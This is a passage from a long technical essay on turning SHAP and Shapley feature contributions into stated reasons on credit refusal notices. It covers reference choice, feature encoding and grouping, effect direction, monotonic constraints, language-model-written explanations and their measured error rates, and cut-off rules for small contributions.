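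FinRegLab explains that lenders have a practical reason to use the highest achievable score as the reference, which is that it stays fixed. A reference near the pass mark would have to move whenever lenders changed their pass marks in response to the economy and competition. The bottom row of the table shows the drawback. Her 15 years of credit history count in her favour in every other comparison, but here they are the second-largest reason against her, just because 40 years would be better. A notice that listed "length of credit history" would lead her to try to improve something on which most approved borrowers do worse than she does. For explaining a refusal, the case looks strongest for a reference near the pass mark and weakest for the best possible record.

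Sudjianto and Burakov found in a simulation that limiting the references to people near the pass mark still doesn't settle which ones to use. They generated credit records with a known risk of default, trained a gradient-boosted model on them and refused the riskiest 20%. They compared refused applicants with people who had passed by no more than 0.3 in log-odds, and tried two ways of choosing 50 references from this group for each applicant. One was to choose at random, and the other was to choose the people whom the model's trees sorted most like the applicant.

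One refused applicant had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. Her contributions, in log-odds, were:

| Block of features | Random references | Most similar references |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Revolving credit (limit, balance, utilization) | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent applications for credit | −0.18 | +0.02 |
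| Installment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random references also used 53% of their limits on average, so her utilization didn't distinguish her from them, but only 54% of them had any delinquency. The similar references had all been delinquent, 40% had an account at least 90 days past due, and their average utilization was 27%. Comparing her with people who shared her delinquency removed most of its contribution from the explanation and made revolving credit the top reason against her. With the random references, revolving credit wouldn't appear among those reasons.

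Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because her ranking changed unusually sharply, but switching between the two groups of people near the pass mark changed the leading block for 32% of the refused applicants. When they kept the references the same and replaced the trained model with the true risk formula, the leading block changed for only about 7%. In this simulation, the choice between the two groups mattered more than the errors in the model. These figures come from one simulated population, and how often reasons would change at a real lender depends on its applicants.

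In the same table, the age of her credit file counted against her in the first comparison (+0.40), even though her oldest account was more than 24 years old. The researchers had built the simulation so that newer files were less risky at high utilization. A lender that translated the +0.40 into "credit history too short" would give her the wrong reason, because it was her long history that counted against her.

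The true risk of default can't decide between the two lists, because the notice has to explain how the lender's model scored the applicant. Sudjianto and Burakov computed how much each block changes the log-odds of actual default once the rest of the record is known. If people with the same other details default 10% of the time, for instance, and learning someone's revolving credit raises that to 20%, the block adds 0.81. For this applicant, delinquency added 2.01 and revolving credit 1.05, so both indicated a higher risk. The researchers caution that this measure describes her actual risk and is not an adverse action reason.

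### Probability or log-odds

A lender can divide the gap in log-odds or the gap in probability. Either scale gives the same decisions, since any pass mark on one has an equivalent on the other. But the contributions can differ, because the average log-odds doesn't generally convert to the average probability. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, the model's log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4, depending on an absent feature. The average is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. If the lender averages the two probabilities instead, it gets 74%, or log-odds of 1.05.

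Computing contributions in log-odds rather than probability can change which reason comes first. Suppose an applicant has log-odds of 0, a default probability of 50%. Of the reference applicants she is compared with, 40% match her except that they have no bankruptcy, and their log-odds are −4. The other 60% match her except for lower utilization, and their log-odds are −2. Averaged over all the reference applicants, bankruptcy contributes 1.6 in log-odds and utilization 1.2. In probability, bankruptcy contributes 19 percentage points and utilization 23. The order changes because going from −2 to −4 doubles the difference from her log-odds but lowers the probability only from 12% to 2%.

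Shapley values rank features in the same order on the log-odds and probability scales when the model is additive in log-odds and the lender uses a single reference, because converting between the scales never changes which of two scores is higher. The order can change when the lender averages over many references or when features interact, and both are normal with machine learning models. Log-odds suit models that add up evidence on that scale, while probabilities are easier to explain to the person affected. Neither scale seems clearly wrong for ranking the reasons, so a lender should at least choose one before seeing which reasons rank highest.

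### How features are encoded

Developers often group a number such as age into bands before a model or an explanation tool uses it. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) tests how this affects SHAP values, using two sets of US census survey data from Virginia in 2018. One has 46,144 records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the other has 25,524 records for predicting who has public health insurance.

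In one example from the income data, age had the largest SHAP value, at 0.99. The researchers then sorted ages into 12 equally wide bands, replaced each age with the median of its band and recomputed the values with the same model. The SHAP value of age dropped to 0.37, the fifth largest. They explain the effect with a hypothetical loan applicant aged 30. If 30 is unusually young for the lender's data, her exact age sets her apart from the reference, but being "under 50" doesn't, because that describes most people.

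When Hwang and colleagues retrained the model on the banded ages, the shifts were larger, and age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking for some people. (The income data has only eight features, but the ranking is longer because the researchers gave each category of features such as race its own column.) Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. These results are weaker evidence of unreliable explanations than the example with the unchanged model, because a model retrained on broad age bands may actually rely less on age.

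The researchers also showed how a company could hide its use of age from an auditor. They kept the model fixed and had an optimization program search for the band edges that pushed age furthest down the ranking. Using two bands, the resulting contributions pointed to the model's actual decision for 88.6% of people in the income data, compared with 94.6% using seven bands. An auditor could detect the mismatches by comparing the contributions with the model's output on the original records, but not if the company hands over only the banded data.

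Race was easier to hide. When Hwang and colleagues merged White and Black people into one category in the insurance data, the importance of race fell to nearly zero, and the contributions still matched the decision for 98% of people. Encoding changes the inputs to the calculation, while grouping sums the contributions after they have been calculated.

### Reporting the choices

Sarpong and Commey classify methods by five choices: how to represent an absent feature, which reference to use, which path to follow from the reference to the record, how to generate artificial records, and what quantity to preserve when passing credit back through a neural network. Each method involves only some of these choices. For example, Integrated Gradients needs a reference and a path, while LIME needs a way to generate artificial records.

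They also propose a checklist of ten things that anyone who publishes contributions should report. For the invented lender, a completed checklist could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Three-feature linear model; log-odds of default |
| Features, grouping and display | No grouping; the notice lists only what raised the risk, without figures |
| Reference | A borrower who only just got approved: 60% utilization, one late payment, 12 years |
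| Absent features | Copied from the reference |
| Path, order or sampling | Not needed, since order makes no difference in a linear model |
| Mathematical properties | Contributions add up exactly to the gap of 0.6 |
| Approximation error | None |
| Sanity check | Contributions change when the lender scrambles the model's weights |
| Test of faithfulness or stability | Setting utilization to 60% lowers the log-odds by 0.9, as the contribution implies |
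| Known weaknesses | Late payments drop off the list because the reference has one too |

A lender with a gradient-boosted model and hundreds of features would have much more to write, especially about absent features and the reference.

Such a record would also help people work out why two explanations disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. They advise checking first whether both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then whether the methods treat absent features alike and share a reference, and then how much of the difference is approximation error. They count a difference as a real disagreement between the methods only if it remains after these checks.

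## Turning contributions into stated reasons

After computing each variable's contribution to the model's output for a refused applicant, a lender adds up the contributions grouped under each reason, ranks the totals and prints the wording for the highest-ranked reasons. The lender makes most of the important choices before anyone applies, when it decides which variables to group together and how to word the reason for each group.

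### Assigning variables to reasons

FinRegLab reports that, with very rare exceptions, each variable belongs to only one reason, but one reason can cover many variables. If a variable belonged to two reasons, the lender would count its contribution twice, and the totals would no longer add up to the gap in the score.

Lenders usually start grouping variables into reasons by looking at how the developers made the variables. For example, the average, highest and lowest card balance all come from the same raw data, so they can share the reason "high credit card balances". Some lenders then look for strong correlations among the remaining variables. They discuss a correlation before grouping the variables, because two variables can rise and fall together without describing the same problem. Other lenders start from how much detail they think applicants need and group the variables to match.

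FinRegLab's refused applicant with several kinds of late card payment shows how much depends on the grouping. These are her eight largest contributions:

| Variable | Applicant's value | Contribution | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments on bank cards, 30 days | 2 | 0.2 | Card delinquencies |
| Late payments on store cards, 30 days | 1 | 0.2 | Card delinquencies |
| Late payments on bank cards, 90 days | 6 | 0.15 | Card delinquencies |
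| Late payments on store cards, 90 days | 3 | 0.15 | Card delinquencies |
| Utilization today | 101% | 0.1 | Utilization |
| Total unsecured debt | $124,058 | 0.1 | Unsecured balances |
| Bankruptcies, 5 years | 1 | 0.1 | Bankruptcy |
| Average utilization, 6 months | 99% | 0.1 | Utilization |

When the variables are grouped as in the last column, her four reasons are delinquencies (0.7), utilization (0.2), unsecured balances (0.1) and bankruptcy (0.1), instead of four reasons that are all delinquencies. Utilization then ranks above unsecured balances and bankruptcy because its group has two variables.

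A finer grouping would give her more detail about her late payments but leave less room for her other problems. If the lender separated bank cards from store cards, each group would total 0.35. Utilization would come third, and unsecured balances and bankruptcy would tie for the fourth and last place on a four-reason notice. Separating the last 30 days from the last 90 would have the same effect, with totals of 0.4 and 0.3.

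The case for grouping is stronger when variables overlap. FinRegLab gives the example of a model that counts late payments over the past 30 days, 90 days, 120 days and year. A single late payment 14 days ago produces four reasons that all give the applicant the same information.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes a Shapley method for adverse action notices. The method can handle about 20 predictors. Larger sets usually contain correlated predictors, and the paper advises lenders to combine these into fewer, distinct measures of creditworthiness before computing contributions. Most lenders seem to do the reverse and compute a contribution for every variable first.

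### Whether the contributions can be added

FinRegLab considers it valid to add the contributions of features grouped under one reason because Shapley values keep their meaning when summed, but cautions that other methods may lack this property. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a group's own Shapley value does not always equal the sum of its members' values. To get the group's own value, the lender treats the group as a single feature and switches all its members from the reference values to the applicant's values at once.

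Both statements are true, and the difference between them can change the reasons listed in a notice. Suppose a model adds 1.2 to the log-odds of default only if an applicant has a late payment on a bank card, a late payment on a store card and high utilization. It also adds 0.5 for recent credit inquiries, whatever else is on the record. The applicant has all four problems and the reference has none. When the lender adds the features one at a time, the 1.2 is credited to whichever of the first three problems is added last. Each is last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets an average of 0.4.

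Now the lender puts the two late payments into one group. If it treats the group as a single feature, the 1.2 depends on only two features, late payments and utilization, and each gets half.

| Reason | Sum of the members' Shapley values | Group's own Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Late card payments | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| High utilization | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Credit inquiries | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.7 | 1.7 |

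A notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries if the lender adds the contributions of the two late-payment variables, but late payments and utilization if it treats those variables as one feature. The first method splits a joint effect by the number of features involved, so late payments get a larger share only because the developers made two variables about them.

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) proves that the two calculations agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. The paper acknowledges that real models and data rarely meet these conditions, though the results can also agree when the conditions fail. For instance, an interaction between two features from different groups causes no difference, because each group gets half of it in both calculations.

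Independence matters because the proof uses the conditional approach to fill in absent features, which spreads credit among correlated features. With the independent approach, the results can differ only if three or more features interact across groups, which is quite possible in a gradient-boosted model with deep trees.

Jullum and colleagues also ran simulations with ten features. In a linear model with added products of two features from different groups, the products made no visible difference, but the results of the two calculations differed more as the features became more correlated. They report large differences for a curved model even when the features were independent. This is puzzling because all the model's interactions were between pairs of features. Errors in their sampling may explain the differences.

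They see no reason to prefer adding up the Shapley values of the features in each group. The sums aren't proper Shapley values for the groups, and they take longer to compute. With 50 features in 5 groups, a lender that computes each feature separately needs over 10 trillion times as many terms as one that computes the groups directly. The time saved matters less to lenders with tree models, because TreeSHAP is already fast.

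For notices, the group's own value seems the better choice, because the applicant reads about late payments as one problem, and its rank shouldn't depend on how many variables the developers created. Adding the variables' contributions is still defensible, since the totals account for the whole gap, but it doesn't follow from FinRegLab's argument that the totals rank the reasons correctly.

A lender can't tell from a group's own value which member to name. For Sudjianto and Burakov's block of credit limit, balance and utilization, for example, a positive value could reflect high utilization, a high balance or a low limit.

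FinRegLab reports that some lenders have begun using Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that can supply both levels of detail. The calculation averages only over orders in which the members of a group enter one after another. In the example above, each of the two late payments gets 0.3, and these add up to the group's value of 0.6.

### What broad groups conceal

Jullum and colleagues applied their method to car insurance data, using a random forest that predicted whether a customer would make a claim. They divided its features into personal information, track record and car information. One customer was a single mother of four who drove 27 miles to work, and two of her children also drove. Personal information raised her predicted risk the most, which the researchers found unsurprising given her commute and the young drivers.

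The group's value doesn't confirm that interpretation. Personal information covered 13 features, including her income, her gender and whether she was a single parent. If the model had penalised her mainly for being a single parent, the chart would look the same. Another customer had a 42-mile commute, but personal information as a whole lowered her predicted risk, so the group's total wouldn't show any penalty for the commute.

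Such a group would defeat most purposes of an adverse action notice. The customer can't check 13 facts for an error without knowing which one mattered, and a company could hide a feature it would rather not disclose among a dozen harmless ones. FinRegLab similarly criticizes phrases such as "poor credit history". They may be adequate for someone with almost no history, but a person with many accounts can't tell from them which account to check.

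Developers can also combine information before it reaches the model. A debt-to-income ratio might use debts from a credit bureau and income from tax records, so an applicant who suspects an error has two sources to check. FinRegLab suggests that a lender could state whether high debts or low income mainly produced the result. Some lenders avoid this ambiguity by keeping debt and income as separate features.

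One reasonable test for a group of variables is whether the applicant would do the same thing about each of them. Counts of the same late payments over 30 and 90 days pass easily, while a group called "personal information" fails. Bank cards and store cards are less clear, because the applicant would have to dispute errors with different companies.

### Getting the direction right

A positive contribution doesn't show whether the applicant's value was high or low. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the log-odds of default at 0% credit utilization, nothing at 30% and 1.2 at 90%. Compared with a reference at 30%, an applicant who never uses her cards gets a contribution of +0.5. If the lender's software chooses the stated reason from the sign alone, her notice will give the false reason "credit usage too high" even though her usage is zero.

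The lender can fix this case by writing two versions of the reason, one for each side of 30%. FinRegLab describes lenders who do this with the number of credit lines, where an applicant can have too few or too many. It stresses that they need careful internal checks to make sure each applicant gets the right version. Regulation B also allows a lender to leave out the direction.

Two versions aren't enough if the direction of a feature's effect depends on the rest of the record. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated credit data includes this kind of dependence. For someone with a ten-year-old credit file, raising utilization from 10% to 30% increases the log-odds of default by 0.60. For someone with a one-year-old file and no account 60 or more days late, the same change lowers them by about 0.07. A model that learned this pattern would predict lower risk at 10% utilization than at 30% for the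 first person, and slightly higher risk for the second.

FinRegLab recommends that lenders look for such patterns with partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies. In the simulation, a plot of the average true log-odds against utilization would rise all the way and not show the reversal, because most files are old enough for higher utilization to mean higher risk. Individual conditional expectation plots, which draw a separate line for each person, would show it. Lenders already use both kinds, but the second seems more important for wording a notice.

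### What it costs to force one direction

Lenders can avoid many of these problems by adding monotonic constraints to the model, which force a feature to act in one direction. For example, a constraint can ensure that predicted risk never falls when utilization rises and everything else stays the same. With this constraint, if the lender compares an applicant with one reference record and utilization has a positive Shapley value, the applicant's utilization must be higher than the reference's. The reason "utilization too high" is therefore true for that comparison.

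The constraint may also make the model less accurate. If people with very little credit are riskier, a model that has to treat less credit as safer will underestimate their risk. FinRegLab notes that developers sometimes let a second variable capture the opposite trend, so that each variable's effect runs in a single direction.

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured the loss on five public datasets about defaults and bankruptcies. Koklev trained gradient-boosted models with and without constraints, using the three most popular software libraries and otherwise identical settings. One measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The other was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise). The figures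 below are averages over the three libraries.

| Dataset | Records | Features constrained | Loss of AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwan Credit | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

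The constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest datasets. The exception was the Polish companies dataset, where performance fell more, especially in the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, which lenders need for setting prices. Koklev suggests that 41 constraints were too many for a dataset of that size. This is plausible, but five datasets are too few to separate the effect of size from that of their other differences.

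Constraints in the wrong direction reduced AUC far more. When Koklev reversed them in one of the libraries, the average loss of AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and the loss on the Give Me Some Credit dataset rose from 0.2% to 21.2%.

These results support constraining features such as late payments, where the direction is obvious. They are less informative about features like credit usage, which can raise risk when it is very low or very high. Koklev constrained only features with a clear direction and recommends leaving ambiguous ones free, so the small losses in the table don't show how large the loss would be if a U-shaped effect were forced into one direction. It may be more honest to leave such a feature unconstrained and omit the direction from the notice.

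### Reasons written by language models

Some developers have replaced fixed phrases with text from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes a software package that sends the language model a table of SHAP values, an image of the SHAP chart, and readable names and descriptions for the features. The developer can add background about the task and choose the text's language and whether it is for a general reader or an expert.

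The prompt also contains fixed instructions to prevent known mistakes. Early on, ChatGPT sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the individual, so the prompt now defines both. It also includes a reminder that the output is a statistical prediction, which matters in the test case, a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests.

Dwiyanti and colleagues showed three versions of the explanation to five laypeople and two doctors, who rated their understanding of each from 1 to 5. The laypeople's average was 1.55 for the chart alone, 2.64 for the chart with text from a simple prompt and 3.28 for the chart with text from the package. The doctors' averages were 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2, and they preferred concise text to more elaborate explanations.

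Seven people are too few for firm conclusions, as the researchers acknowledge. Laypeople's confidence that they understood the model's reasoning rose from 1.6 to 3.8, but the researchers didn't test whether participants had actually understood it or whether the text was accurate. In one sample text, the language model attributed a patient's high liver enzyme level to "possible liver damage" or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". The liver model used only laboratory results and demographic data, so the remark about alcohol didn't come from that model or its SHAP values, though a patient could easily take it as a reason for the prediction.

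### How often the narratives are wrong

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) checked explanations written by language models against the SHAP values behind them. They trained random forests on four public datasets about credit, employees, secondary-school students and law school graduates. From each dataset they took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction, such as a refused loan, and had five language models write an explanation for each person.

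The prompt to the language model described the data and what SHAP values mean. It listed all the person's feature values next to the averages or distributions among accepted people, and gave the predicted probability and the decision threshold. It included SHAP values for only the three features with the largest values, regardless of sign, followed by instructions for writing the text.

To score the results, Van den Bulck and colleagues had another language model extract each text's claims about each feature without seeing the prompt. They compared these claims with the data to check whether the text gave the right value and sign (raising or lowering the risk) for each feature and put the top features in the right order. They checked 100 of the extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

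| Language model | Value correct | Sign correct | Rank correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

The two most expensive models made the fewest errors. Each text covers three features, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's sign error rate of 1.4% means that up to about 4% of its texts still contain a reason with the wrong sign. For GPT-4o mini, the share is at least 29% and could be much higher.

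Most sign errors made the explanation more believable. In 86% of them, the explanation gave a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In the credit data, for example, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk, as did a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described such features correctly, while the two most expensive models did so 80% to 94% of the time. The language models replaced true but odd facts about the scoring model with plausible false ones, which the CFPB's interpretation doesn't allow in a notice.

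The choice of features in the prompt caused some of the errors. For a third of the students, all three top features pointed towards passing, but the prompt still asked for an explanation of why the student had to take remedial classes. The two Mistral models described these strengths as weaknesses. One told students with no failed classes that their record showed "challenges in the past". The researchers set the threshold for remedial classes at a predicted failure risk of only 10%, which probably made such cases common. A US lender that passes on only the contributions that raised the risk would avoid this problem, though a language model could still word those reasons wrongly.

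### Errors that fall unevenly on social groups

Van den Bulck and colleagues also tested whether the quality of the texts differed between social groups. The random forests never used protected attributes such as gender or race. The researchers wrote three versions of each prompt: one with the person's true attributes, one without them, and one with a single attribute swapped. If changing only the attribute changes the text, the language model is responding to that attribute. Otherwise, the difference between groups must come from other features.

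The errors in sign, value and rank came mostly from other features. In the employee data, having one to five years of work experience always lowered the predicted risk of leaving, but GPT-4o mini described it as raising the risk in 37 of 39 texts. Of the women, 53% had this much experience, compared with 26% of the men. As a result, the texts got the sign of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Accuracy differed similarly between younger and older employees, and it hardly changed when the researchers relabelled younger employees as older.

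Labels had more influence on what else the texts mentioned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants that protected attributes such as race played no role in the decision, compared with 12% of white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10%. The statement was true, but it took up part of the 250-word limit. With race in the prompt, texts for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 28.0% without it.

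GPT-4.1 also wrote less positively about boys than about girls in the student data, and relabelling girls as boys made the texts about them only as positive as those about boys.

Leaving protected attributes out of the prompt removed most of the differences in content and tone, but it didn't prevent the sign errors. GPT-4o mini sometimes replaced an employee's record of outside job offers with the most common value among accepted employees, and it did this more often without the protected attributes (20 of 38 cases) than with them (6 of 38). Only the two most expensive models, used without protected attributes, showed no significant differences between groups, though samples of 100 people per dataset could easily miss small differences.

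That combination has a privacy drawback. A lender can run a small model on its own computers, but using one of the more accurate models usually means sending the applicant's profile to an outside company. With either model, the lender already knows the correct value, sign and rank of each feature in the prompt, so it could check every text before sending it and replace any that fail with fixed phrases. Such a check would still have passed the remark about alcohol, because the text gave the right value for the enzyme and correctly described it as raising the predicted risk.

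## Dropping small contributions

After grouping and wording its reasons, a lender usually still has more than will fit on a notice, so it needs a cut-off rule to decide which contributions to show. The contributions it leaves out add up to the omitted remainder. This remainder is trivial for many applicants, but for others it is larger than any listed reason, and the lender would not have refused them on the listed reasons alone.

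### The case for cutting

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, argue that people cannot process a lot of information at once, so even a faithful explanation may be too hard to understand if it uses every feature of a large model. The Colorado screeners who first saw all 461 features made a similar complaint. Many small contributions can also obscure a large one. If one contribution is 1.5 and forty others are 0.01 each, the forty add up to only 0.4, and an applicant who reads them all learns little more than from the largest alone.

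Some small contributions are noise. KernelSHAP works from a sample of feature sets, so it can report a small contribution for a feature that has none. Suppose a hundred features contribute nothing for a certain applicant, and the sampling errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03 in log-odds. Four or five of these features will then seem to contribute more than 0.06, positive or negative. If the lender shows only contributions of at least 0.10 in size, it will still show a false one for about one in twelve such applicants.

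Whether it is worse to show a false reason or to omit a true one depends on the reader. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of how proteins interact. The applicant needs a fairly short list with no false reasons, because acting on a false reason would not change her result. The scientist would rather weed out a few false leads than miss a real one, and has time for a longer list. Their view of the applicant seems right if she wants to improve her record. If she suspects an error in it, her needs are closer to the scientist's, because she won't think to check a feature the lender left out.

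### Sixteen contributions

The following example is constructed to show what a cut can do. A lender has an additive model with sixteen features and refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 0.30, which corresponds to log-odds of −0.85. Its reference borrower has log-odds of −2.0, a probability of 0.12. A refused applicant has these contributions:

| Feature | Contribution (log-odds) | Share of absolute total |
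|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +0.60 | 22.9% |
| Recent applications for credit | +0.45 | 17.2% |
| Length of credit history | −0.31 | 11.8% |
| Time in current job | +0.30 | 11.5% |
| Card balance in each of the past 12 months | +0.08 each, +0.96 together | 3.1% each, 36.6% together |
| Sum | +2.00 | |

The last column ignores signs, so the shares are out of 2.62. Her log-odds are 0 and her probability of default is 0.50.

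Now suppose the lender shows only contributions of at least 0.10. All twelve monthly balances disappear, and with them 0.96 of the net 2.00. Because the model is additive, the lender can calculate what would happen to a borrower who differed from the reference only in certain features:

| Features that differ from the reference | Log-odds | Probability of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen | 0.00 | 0.500 | Refuse |
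| The four that pass the threshold | −0.96 | 0.277 | Approve |
| The three of those that count against her | −0.65 | 0.343 | Refuse |
| The twelve monthly balances | −1.04 | 0.261 | Approve |

The four displayed features would have led to an approval by themselves, and so would the twelve balances. The refusal depended on both groups together, so it would be wrong to call the balances the real reason and the other features a distraction.

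If the lender also drops her credit history because it counted in her favour, the list of reasons looks better than it is. The three remaining features are enough for a refusal only when her credit history is left out. With it included, the same three features lead to an approval. A lender that tested its stated reasons using only those three features would be wrongly reassured. Sufficiency scores, which researchers use to test explanations, rest on a similar idea.

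If a notice has room for four adverse reasons and an applicant's first three are late payments, credit applications and time in her job, the lender has to pick the fourth from twelve monthly card balances with identical contributions. Its software might take whichever comes first in the data. If that is March, the notice would name her March card balance, and she could easily conclude that something went wrong that month.

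If the lender groups the twelve balances before dropping small contributions, as in FinRegLab's example of late card payments, together they contribute 0.96 and become the largest reason. They are also the only reason that would have reversed the decision if it alone had been changed to the reference level. Her probability of default would then have been 0.277, whereas it would still have been 0.35 if she had had no more late payments than the reference borrower.

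The example is extreme, but FinRegLab gives reasons to expect milder cases. A single feature is likely to matter less in a machine learning model than in a traditional regression with few features. The machine learning model may also include many variations on one concept, which spreads the concept's effect across them.

### Five cut-off rules

Most cut-off rules compare the size of a contribution, |φᵢ|, with some standard. They differ in what they protect the reader from.

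Under the largest-k rule, the lender shows the k features with the largest |φᵢ|, or the k largest among those that count against the applicant. This rule suits a printed form because everyone gets a list of the same length. Shanklin and colleagues point out that choosing the k largest Shapley contributions produces the notice with the highest average contribution among all possible notices with k reasons. However, k doesn't depend on how many serious problems the applicant has. If k is 4, someone with one serious problem also gets three trivial reasons, and someone with eight serious problems sees only half of them.

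A fixed-size rule shows every feature with |φᵢ| ≥ t. It treats a given effect the same for everyone, whatever else is on their records, and the lender can set t well above the sampling error. The number of reasons shown varies and can be zero. An applicant with twenty-five contributions of 0.08 would have the same score as the applicant in the example, but would get no reasons if t were 0.10.

A share rule shows feature i if |φᵢ| / Σⱼ|φⱼ| > s. The rule works on any scale, so the same s can be used for a model that predicts euros and one that predicts log-odds. With s at 5%, at most nineteen features can pass, and an applicant with twenty equal contributions gets an empty list. The denominator also includes features that count in the applicant's favour, so an unrelated strength can push a reason off her list.

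Under a cumulative coverage rule, the lender sorts the contributions by size and keeps adding features until the ones shown make up a proportion c of the absolute total:

Σ |φᵢ| over the features shown ≥ c × Σⱼ|φⱼ|

Of the five rules, only this one directly limits the omitted remainder, to at most 1 − c of the absolute total. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods Without Ground Truth*, use a version of it for neural networks that classify images. They mask the pixels with the smallest contributions, up to 5% of the absolute total, and measure how much the network's internal features change. Masking 2%, 5% or 10% produced similar-looking images and did not significantly change their conclusions. But an image has thousands of pixels. For the applicant with sixteen contributions, moving from 2% to 10% lets the lender drop three features instead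 of none, which still leaves her thirteen to read.

The last rule keeps contributions that are statistically distinguishable from zero. The lender shows a feature if |φ̂ᵢ| > 1.96 × SEᵢ, where φ̂ᵢ is the estimated contribution and SEᵢ is its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. If the true contribution is zero, the estimate passes only 5% of the time. This is a good way to screen out noise but a poor way to shorten a list, because even a tiny contribution passes if its standard error is small enough. More computing time shrinks the standard errors, so more features pass. If the contributions are exact, every feature with a nonzero contribution passes.

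The table shows the result of applying each rule to the sixteen contributions.

| Rule | Setting | Features shown | Omitted remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest k, either sign | k = 4 | 4 | +0.96 |
| Largest k, adverse only | k = 4 | 4, including one monthly balance | +0.57 |
| Fixed size | t = 0.10 | 4 | +0.96 |
| Share of absolute total | s = 5% | 4 | +0.96 |
| Cumulative coverage | c = 80% | 10 | +0.48 |
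| Cumulative coverage | c = 95% | 15 | +0.08 |
| Distinguishable from zero | Exact contributions | 16 | 0 |

A lender that says it ignores "anything under 5%" could mean that it drops every feature with a share below 5%, which removes twelve features, or that it drops the smallest features until their shares add up to 5%, which removes one.

Subhash and colleagues observe that contributions sometimes fall into a high group and a group near zero, but in most cases there is no obvious place to cut. They describe researchers who avoid choosing a cut-off by evaluating explanations at many cut-offs and averaging the results. A lender can't do this because it has to send one list. The sixteen contributions seem to have a natural break between 0.30 and 0.08, yet cutting there removes almost half of the net gap. Each contribution below a wide break is small, but their total may still be large.

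### What software shows by default

Credit notices limit the number of reasons to four or five, and the Colorado screeners' tool limits the number of factors to ten. Software libraries for plotting contributions use cutoffs based on counts and shares.

The force plot in the SHAP library draws contributions as forces pushing the prediction up or down. By default, it names only features whose contribution is larger than 5% of the absolute total. Snowflake's *Force plots* gives the same default for charts on the company's data platform. SHAP's waterfall plot, which stacks the contributions one below another, has at most ten rows and groups the smallest features in the bottom one. In the example in SHAP's *waterfall plot*, which explains a prediction about whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the three least important features share a row.

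Packages for the programming language R have similar limits. DALEX's *plot.predict_parts* shows up to ten features by default. In shapviz, the default limit is ten for the *SHAP Waterfall Plot* but six for the *SHAP Force Plot*, although both charts show the same kind of values.

With these defaults, the applicant's explanation would depend on which SHAP chart the developer used. The force plot would name four features. The waterfall plot would name nine, five of them monthly balances, and combine the other seven balances in a row worth +0.56, nearly as much as her late payments. The waterfall plot is cluttered, but it shows that the named features leave out a large contribution.

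Some software can drop features while calculating contributions. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* describes an option that limits how many feature effects the calculation returns. KernelSHAP makes its contributions add up to the full difference between the prediction and the baseline, so if it returns ten features out of sixteen, those ten may absorb the effects of the other six. The omitted remainder would then appear to be zero. A developer who wants to report the remainder should compute all the contributions before dropping the small ones.

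These defaults are mainly for data scientists, who can change them. But if a developer puts one of these charts into a product without changing the setting, the product uses the library's cut-off rule. Round numbers like 5% and ten look more like conventions of chart design than judgements about which reasons matter.

### Measuring complexity

Bhatt and colleagues propose a measure of how complex an explanation is. They first convert each contribution to its share of the absolute total, as in the share rule:

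P(i) = |φᵢ| / Σⱼ|φⱼ|

The complexity is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread:

complexity = −Σᵢ P(i) ln P(i)

The entropy is zero if one feature has the whole total, and it reaches its maximum of ln d if d features have equal shares. For sixteen features the maximum is 2.77. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a more intuitive figure, the number of equal contributions that would be just as complex.

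| Explanation of the refused applicant | Entropy | Equivalent number of equal contributions |
|---|---|---|
| All sixteen features | 2.42 | 11.2 |
| The four features of at least 0.10 | 1.34 | 3.8 |
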